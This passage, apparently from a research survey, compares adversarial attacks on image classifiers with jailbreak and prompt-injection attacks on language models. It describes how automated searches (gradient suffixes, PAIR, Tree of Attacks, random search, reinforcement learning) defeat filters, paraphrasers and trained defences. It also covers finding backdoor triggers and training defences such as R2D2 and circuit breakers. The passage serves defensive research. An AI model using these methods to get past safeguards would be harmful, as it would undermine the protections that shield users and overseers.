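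Another weakness is that the suffixes look strange. Some contain readable fragments, and Zou and colleagues noticed one that nearly spelled out the search's goal of an agreeable opening. But most of the text is a jumble of word pieces and punctuation, so Jain and colleagues' filter caught nearly all of the suffixes. The size limit kept image attacks inconspicuous, but nothing in this search's loss keeps the text inconspicuous.

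### Searching with language models

Other researchers kept the automated search but let a language model suggest the changes. Chao and colleagues developed one such method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt in ordinary language, such as one that uses role play or appeals to authority. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the judge's score, and tries again. PAIR runs 30 conversations with up to three attempts in each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per request.

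PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, with an average of 10 prompts per success. Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 runs. Comparing these counts overstates how much computation PAIR saves, because in each PAIR attempt the attacker model writes a prompt and the target generates up to 150 tokens, while each run in the gradient search only scores a fixed opening to the reply. Even so, the average PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. PAIR also doesn't need the target's weights, and it succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 and 73% to Google's Gemini. It succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2, both of which had also resisted suffixes.

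*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a branching search. At each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt. Before any reach the target, an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. It then scores the target's replies to the rest and keeps the best prompts for the next round. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4, using an average of 28.8 prompts, while PAIR succeeded on 60% of the same requests, using an average of 37.7. When the researchers allowed only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they stopped discarding weak prompts early, the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

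The resulting prompts are readable, so a filter for improbable text is unlikely to catch them. The procedure still resembles Greedy Coordinate Gradient, since both use little compute to propose a set of changes, test each one on the target, and keep the best. But the proposals now come from a model instead of a gradient, and the model can use the meaning of a refusal to decide what to try next. Image research therefore contributed only the general idea of an automated search against a measurable goal, which many other fields also use.

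Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks, language-model attacks and human efforts as versions of one loop, in which an attacker proposes prompts, scores them, selects the best and updates the method. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching directly in text. One alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a language model suggests prompts, each prompt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that score highly. Against one defence, which adds a specially optimised instruction to the prompt, this attack succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, so a well-tuned gradient search can still be about as good.

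Researchers still use gradients. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient as a standard benchmark for the safety of language models. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) raised the method's success rate and cut its running time by running many short searches, then extending the promising ones. The largest recent improvement came from automating the research. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to more than 30 published white-box attacks wrote their own versions. These succeeded on 80% of test requests against an OpenAI safeguard model, where existing attacks had stayed below 50%. They also succeeded on 100% against a model hardened to resist prompt injection, where the best earlier automated attack had reached 82%. The agents mostly recombined and tuned published methods, adding few new ideas.

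These gains apply only to models whose weights the attacker has. If recombining old methods can add this much, then earlier gradient searches failed against language models partly because the attacks were poorly tuned, as Carlini and colleagues had suspected in 2023.

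## Testing defences against attackers who know them

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad, and researchers working on image classifiers repeatedly mistook the second case for the first. They eventually adopted the rule that anyone who proposes a defence should test it with an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. The rule doesn't depend on pixels or ε, so it should apply unchanged to language models if anything from image research does.

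### An older rule

Security researchers had the same rule long before. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if everything except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues followed this principle in their 2019 advice on testing image defences. They considered it unreasonable to expect a defence's design to stay secret, even when the attacker can't see the model's weights. A defence may still keep the random numbers it draws secret, like a key, as long as the test assumes that the attacker knows their distribution.

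People who filtered spam learned from spammers that defences should be tested against attackers who know them. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a 2004 paper, describes how junk email once had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!". When email programs began to filter on these, spammers distorted the words in ways that people could still read. According to the paper, spammers would get round any new filter in time. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field that starts with attacks on such filters, links the surge of interest after 2014 to several misconceptions about how to evaluate security.

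Nobody needed image research to learn that defences should be tested against attackers who know them. But spam filters face attackers who adapt to them soon after installation, whether or not their designers planned for it, while most image defences had no real attackers. A weak image defence could therefore look strong until a researcher tried to break it.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They tested ten methods for detecting attacked images, taken from seven papers, against three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but doesn't have a copy. The third knows everything, including the detector's weights.

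Even against the attacker who did not know about them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against the attacker who knew everything, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a separate neural network that its designers had trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the unaware attacker's images. To attack it with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an eleventh label, "attack", whose score is

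(detector's score + 1) × highest score among the ten ordinary labels

A positive detector score marks the input as a suspected attack. If the highest ordinary score is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh label scores 12, so the merged classifier chooses it. If the detector's score is −0.5, the eleventh label scores only 4, and the merged classifier chooses the ordinary label. An attacker who makes the merged classifier choose a wrong ordinary label has therefore fooled both the original classifier and the detector. The usual gradient attack did this every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

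The formula keeps all eleven scores on a similar scale, which makes the search easier. Carlini and Wagner warned that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. Even an attacker who knows everything about a defence can fail by choosing a poor loss function.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks on several combinations of weak defences, including combined detectors. None of the combinations resisted an adaptive attacker much better than its parts did alone.

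### Defences that only block the search

By 2018, defenders routinely tested against multi-step gradient attacks. But a defence can stop these attacks without making the classifier more robust, by leaving the attacker with no useful gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. The harmful perturbations within ε still exist, and an attacker can find them with another method.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to get round the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below the level its developers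 had claimed.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. Most tiny changes to a pixel therefore have no effect, so attackers can't use the gradient to decide how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. At the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the defenders' own attack.

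The defenders had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Because the training had used a weak attack, the network remained vulnerable to stronger ones.

Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. This reduced the accuracy of one such defence from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible".

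Gradient masking often leaves a trace in the defenders' own results. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so

accuracy under the best white-box attack ≤ accuracy under the best black-box attack

If a defence appears to do better against a white-box attacker than against a strictly less powerful one, the white-box search has failed. Researchers call this hardness inversion. In the thermometer results, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on attack images computed on a different network.

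Athalye and colleagues listed this as one of five warning signs. The others are that a single large step works better than many small ones, that random guessing finds errors the gradient search missed, that a larger ε doesn't help the attacker, and that an attack with no size limit sometimes fails.

Carlini gave a more extreme example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where he described testing a defence that appeared in 2024 at one of the top computer security conferences. Its classifier was right on 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. No working attack can raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image alone. Anyone who had applied the 2018 list would have been suspicious of this result. The defenders had noticed it and offered an explanation in their paper. Carlini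 reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, following it in the other direction should lower it. He changed one character of the code so that the attack minimised the loss instead of maximising it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The absence of all five warning signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound, because some defences that add random noise to the network can mask gradients without showing these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat their absence as proof.

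### Tests that were adaptive only in name

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. In most cases accuracy fell to that of a baseline model without the defence. They had chosen the thirteen before knowing whether the attacks would succeed, and they reported all the results.

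Defenders often made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Some also chose a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal, so even optimising it perfectly could have produced a failed attack. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that no single approach worked on all thirteen defences they tested, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A good score against a standard package such as AutoAttack, also from 2020, is therefore limited evidence that a defence works. Someone also has to study the defence closely and try hard to break it, which its designers may be reluctant to do.

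### The first defences for chatbots

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tried three kinds of defence from image research on language models and designed attacks to beat them. Their filter for improbable text was fairly effective. The best attack used suffixes of 10 tokens, half the usual length, and these got past a stricter version of the filter only 32% of the time.

In another defence, a second language model paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. This cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' suffixes on the chatbot Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. It also reduced the quality of ordinary replies by about 10%. With white-box access to a paraphrasing model, researchers found a string that the model paraphrased into an exact copy of a 10-token attack. An attacker who knows the paraphraser could therefore probably get past this defence.

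Splitting tokens into smaller pieces lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna to 52%. An adaptive attack designed for this defence succeeded only 11% of the time, much less often than the attack it was meant to improve on.

Jain and colleagues found filtering and rewriting far more promising for text than they had been for images, but warned that this might be because methods of searching for text attacks were weak. They also thought white-box robustness was too strict a requirement for many systems, noting that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret model parameters. Relying on secret parameters fits Kerckhoffs's principle only if they work like a key, so that attackers can't succeed without them. But Zou and colleagues' suffixes had already worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters were secret.

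Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted their attack to each model and succeeded on all 50 test requests for nearly every leading model they tried, though the rate for GPT-4 Turbo was 96%. They started from a handwritten template with a slot for the harmful request. Where they could see the model's output probabilities, they added a 25-token suffix and changed a few neighbouring tokens at a time, keeping each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". This method, called random search, needs no gradients, and they had already used it successfully on image classifiers.

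Their results for R2D2, an open model whose developers had trained it to resist Greedy Coordinate Gradient, show what a fixed set of attacks can miss:

| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 6% |
| Tree of Attacks | 61% |
| Standard template | 8% |
| Standard template with random search | 12% |
| Template containing an example of a harmful reply | 90% |
| The same template with random search | 100% |

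The first two figures come from an earlier benchmark that used different requests and a different judge. The template that worked on R2D2 was less effective on models such as Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. They used GPT-4 as the judge and acknowledged that its top score doesn't guarantee that a reply would be useful to an attacker. GPT-4 wrongly counted several of Claude 2.1's replies as jailbreaks.

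The same team also won a contest to find secret trigger strings that the organisers had trained into five copies of a Llama 2 model. It succeeded mainly because it knew how the organisers had made the models. The vocabulary had 32,001 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. The team guessed that training had shifted the embeddings of the trigger tokens more than most, so it compared the copies to see which embeddings differed. For four of the five copies, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens, or at most about 900 million strings, which was few enough for random search.

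### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind in October 2025. They chose twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, from four families:

- Three add instructions to the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four use a separate model to filter inputs or outputs: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
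- Two rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about: Data Sentinel and MELON.

The researchers also had four kinds of attacker: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites promising prompts, and people. They didn't test any defence against all four. Instead, they picked the attackers that seemed most likely to succeed against each defence, and used gradient search only once. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the results aren't a ranking of the defences.

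The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the twelve. Against MetaSecAlign, for example, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96%. The lowest rate was 71%, against PIGuard. Data Sentinel was tested differently, with the attacker trying to make the model do another task, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy.

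For seven of the defences, the researchers ran the same prompt injection tests on several underlying models. The attacker had to make an AI assistant take an unwanted action, such as sending an email. These are the success rates for a fixed attack and for the adaptive search on two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
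|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing a new defence on that model with that attack would have produced a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

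Some of the defences seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would have broken these combinations too, which is plausible but untested. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by the assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%.

On a third model, Llama 3.3, the fixed attack succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. The search reached 76% without any information about MELON, and 95% once it had the details of the method. Most of the gain came from trying repeatedly rather than from knowing the defence, which suggests that keeping a defence secret would protect it only slightly against someone who can keep trying.

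The reinforcement learning attacks also weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptation. The researchers gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and it developed attacks through trial and error. People still had to write a scoring rule for each defence, and a poor rule misled the search. In one case the model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

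### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in the human half of the test, an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's actions as it responded to their text, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them.

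The gap probably reflects, in part, a difference in effort. The 100% figure pools the attempts of up to several hundred people on each combination, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison shows that a crowd finds attacks that a single automated run misses, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert does better than the software.

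The contest also shows that a defence can make successful attacks rarer even if it doesn't stop them all. MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one in 9 to one in 250. For GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These rates are rough because the participants' skill and effort varied, but the reduction for Gemini would still matter to an attacker who risks discovery with every attempt.

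### Why defenders had to learn it again

The 2025 results closely repeat those of 2017, 2018 and 2020. Nasr and colleagues presented no fundamentally new attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only familiar tools. On this evidence, the rule that defences should be tested against attackers who know them carried over better than any particular attack or defence.

Defenders, however, had mostly stopped testing against attackers who knew their defences. Nasr and colleagues found that defenders usually tested against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or ran a general attack such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. They called adaptive testing for language models strictly worse than it had been for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Tramèr and colleagues' estimate that almost nobody ran adaptive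 tests on image defences in 2017. Language model testing compares less favourably with image defence testing in 2020, when nearly everyone at least tried to run adaptive tests.

Ignorance of the image research can't fully explain why text defences were tested so weakly, because Wagner co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers on broken image defences as well as StruQ and MetaSecAlign. A more likely reason is that attacks on text take much more computation. Nasr and colleagues also think researchers approached language models as if they were image classifiers. Image research may therefore have done some harm here, by accustoming people to a standard attack that was strong and took little computation. A low success rate for the standard text attack was much weaker evidence that a defence worked.

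Even the same attack can give quite different results under different settings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on one Llama model with several reasonable settings. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. Small test sets add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

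The rule of testing defences against attackers who know them carried over to language models better than the warning signs for gradient masking did. On the defended model R2D2, the black-box Tree of Attacks succeeded ten times as often as the white-box gradient attack. On an image classifier, that would strongly suggest masking, but black-box methods often beat gradient search even on language models that have no special defence. This pattern, called hardness inversion, still shows that the white-box attack was inadequate, but it is no longer strong evidence about the defence.

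Image research produced people with long practice at breaking defences. Carlini co-wrote all four major studies from 2017 to 2025, and Tramèr co-wrote the last two. Cryptographers could have stated the principle just as well, but they had less experience of how tests of neural networks go wrong.

Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences that includes CaMeL, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the test scenarios. Athalye and colleagues had similarly excluded two image defences that came with mathematical proofs. In CaMeL and similar systems, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a new action to the plan. But an assistant often has to read something before it can know what to do next. Nasr and colleagues note that such systems suit only some tasks, and recommend testing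 them on tasks where the plan depends on what the assistant reads. The approach also offers no protection against jailbreaks, which come from the user.

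## Adversarial training and its limits

Only two of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 were as robust as their developers claimed, and both used adversarial training. Adversarial training is still the main defence for image classifiers, but it lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, takes a lot of computation and protects mostly against the kind of attack used in training. All three problems reappeared when researchers tried it on language models.

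### Training on the worst change

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on attacked pictures in 2014, using their one-step method. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a single optimisation problem. With θ standing for the network's weights, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the average got close to zero, almost no change within the limit would fool the network on those images, including changes nobody had tried.

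For CIFAR-10, one round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training photographs and move each to a random point within 8 levels of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of projected gradient descent on each photograph, moving every value by 2 levels per step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Hold the attacked photographs fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on them.
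4. Discard the attacked photographs. The next time a photograph comes up, attack it again from scratch, because the weights have changed.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows the effect of one round of adversarial training. Its weights were (3, −2, 4, −1), and the attack changed the image to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9), which lowered the score for the correct label from 0.5 to −0.5. The gradient for the weights is the attacked image multiplied by −0.62, where 0.62 is the probability the classifier assigned to the wrong label after the attack. Subtracting this gradient from the weights changes them to (3.31, −1.75, 4.19, −0.44). The original image now scores 1.28, and the worst attack within the limit lowers that only to 0.32, so the classifier labels the attacked image correctly. The attack can now shift the score by 0.97 instead of 1.0, because the absolute values of the weights add up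 to less.

Step 3 treats the attack as fixed, even though the best attack changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack truly maximizes the loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. At this perturbation limit, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to recognise the narrow set of patterns it produces and had no resistance to the multi-step version. Small networks trained on strong attacks predicted the same label for every image, even though they could learn the task from ordinary images.

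### What it costs on images

The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. That loss is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

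Some of this loss may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple artificial task. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used the same task to explain why protection against perturbations measured by one norm may not extend to those measured by another.

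In one version of the task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 reverses the average of each weak feature, so their sum is almost always wrong. The strong feature barely moves, so a classifier that resists this attacker has to rely on it, which limits accuracy to 95%. An L1 attacker has a limit on the total change across all features. With a limit of 2, this attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can hardly affect the sum of the weak features, which typically has a magnitude of about 300. A classifier that resists the L1 attacker therefore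 has to rely on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, which is no better than guessing.

Real photographs are more complicated, but the same conflict appears. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ attacks with a limit of 4/255, half the usual one:

| What the attacker may choose from | Trained on L∞ attacks only | Trained on both kinds |
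|---|---|---|
| L∞ changes | 71.0% | – |
| L∞ or L1 changes | 16.4% | 61.1% |
| L∞ changes, or rotations and shifts | 8.7% | 65.7% |

Training against both pixel changes and rotation-and-shift attacks recovered most of the lost robust accuracy, but training takes more computation with each kind of attack added. The network also remained more vulnerable to attacks that mixed the two. Combining a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change cut robust accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack and also found that L∞ training failed to generalise to the other kinds.

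Training a network to resist even one kind of attack takes a lot of computation. With the ten-step attack that is now common, each training update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Robust networks also need far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to train their best network.

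### Progress on CIFAR-10

Researchers have raised robust accuracy at 8/255 a long way since 2017, but progress has slowed:

| First released | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | Training on multi-step attacks |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | Larger network, extra photographs |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 50 million synthetic images, new network design |
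| April 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | More synthetic images, better balance of data and network size |
| June 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Extra processing after training |
| 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% | A vision transformer instead of the usual design |

The first figure comes from 20 steps of projected gradient descent and would probably be a point or two lower under AutoAttack, which produced the others. The 2020 result is from Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, and the April 2024 result is from Bartoldson and colleagues. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the June record by replacing small variations in the best existing network's internal values with their average. This can mask gradients, so the last 1.6 points are a little less certain than the rest, although one of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients. The vision transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets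 on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

Robust accuracy rose by about 20 points in the three years to 2020 and by 9 points in the next four. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said it had "plateaued" since 2020. That was slightly too harsh at the time, but it fits what has happened since. In July 2026, Bunzel still listed the June 2024 network as the best on the main public leaderboard. The leaderboard's newest entries for this test also dated from 2024, so researchers may have lost interest as well as run out of ideas.

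Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the existing methods could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, then fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about a billion times as many as they used for their best network, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

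They then looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled that network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled them, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, either because they were ambiguous or because they clearly showed something else. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90%, close to the limit that the curves predicted. The sample of people was tiny, but the result weakens the assumption that 8/255 is small enough to preserve the label. Attacks on ordinary networks look like faint noise, but an attack sometimes has to change what the picture shows to fool a robust network.

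Removing the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Most of the gap between them is therefore a real weakness of the network.

### Putting the attack in the loop for text

To train a language model in the same way, developers would need a new attack prompt for each example at each update. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) identifies the computation needed to find strong prompts as the limit on this approach. Seven gradient steps are enough to find an attack on a photograph, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs many thousands of runs of the model to find a prompt. Jain and colleagues tried a simpler form of adversarial training on a chatbot in 2023, with little success.

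Mazeika and colleagues made adversarial training work with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, introduced in *HarmBench* (2024). Finding a single attack prompt took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. R2D2 searches for eight attack prompts before each of its 500 weight updates, so running every search in full would have taken eight A100s about a week. R2D2 took 16 hours on the same hardware.

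The saving came from a shortcut that other researchers had developed for image classifiers in 2019, which is to reuse earlier attacks instead of starting again. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. Before each update it picks eight and improves them with just five rounds of search against the current weights. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool, to keep the attacks varied. It then adjusts the weights to lower

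−log(1 − P(harmful opening)) − log P(refusal) + ordinary training loss

The first two terms use the probabilities of replies to the attacked prompt. The first pushes the model away from the opening that the attack is meant to produce, and the second pushes it towards a fixed refusal. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so the third term, computed on ordinary conversations, is meant to prevent this. Image classifiers have less need for such a term, because the correct label varies from picture to picture and a network that always gives the same answer scores badly.

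Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for the similarly sized version of Llama 2, which had been the most resistant open model. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5.

The gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which another language model writes the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers might need to train on several different attacks. Tree of Attacks and a well-chosen handwritten template later got past R2D2 on most requests. An L∞-trained network fails in much the same way on rotated images.

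Adversarial training also reduced ordinary usefulness more than it had first appeared to. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) noticed that safety tests had used the chat format, with markers around the user's message, while usefulness tests had left the markers out. Real users can't switch formats depending on what they ask. When the researchers sent harmless requests in the chat format, the R2D2 model often refused them. It had partly learned to refuse requests based on the format and phrasing of its training examples instead of their content.

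### A size limit inside the model

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over words. They attacked the token embeddings directly, in small steps. If dᵢ is the change to the embedding of token i, the limit is

‖dᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

They set ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model, and searched with ten gradient steps. This is Mądry and colleagues' procedure with embeddings in place of pixels. It is the most direct borrowing from the image work in language model research, and it keeps the norm and the size limit that critics had said no real attacker would respect.

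The limit even serves its original purpose again, which is to keep the correct response the same. A slightly altered request for bomb-making instructions is presumably still one, so the model should still refuse. Without the limit, the search could move the embeddings until they no longer represented a harmful request, and training would then teach the model to refuse requests it should answer.

An attacker could submit any image within the limit. In a language model, however, a change of 5% to 10% is probably too small to turn one token's embedding into another's, so a user could type almost none of the inputs within the limit. Developers who use this method hope that training against these impossible inputs will also help the model resist text that users can type. The image results on L∞ and L1 suggest that it may not.

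Finding one attack took about 1/128 as much computation as in R2D2, and the whole training took about 1/299 as much. Across five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the training substantially increased resistance to Greedy Coordinate Gradient and to two attacks that produce more varied prompts. The models also refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model did. The evidence is thin, though, because testing took so much computation that the researchers used only 40 harmful requests. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could be as high as 7%.

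Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations that pass between the model's layers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed a general version, which searches for any change to the activations that makes the model's usual answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues then searched for changes that produce specific harmful replies, and reported better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) accepts that such methods make large-scale training practical, but argues that they cover too narrow a range of behaviour. The model is trained to resist changes that push it towards the replies on a list, but a jailbreak can push it towards others.

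*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) removes the search. It estimates the direction in which a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests with that component deleted. The researchers recomputed the direction every four updates from 32 sampled instructions. The method has no ε, but it assumes that jailbreaks mostly work by suppressing that one signal.

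### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Andy Zou and others proposed circuit breakers, a different way of training on activations. The method disrupts the internal state that accompanies harmful output, so that the model can't continue a harmful reply even if a jailbreak gets it started. It doesn't simulate an attack or teach the model to refuse.

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. On harmful text, it penalises the new activations for pointing in the same direction as the old ones, and the penalty reaches zero once the two are at right angles. On harmless text, it penalises any distance between them:

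harmful text: max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new activations)

harmless text: ‖old activations − new activations‖₂

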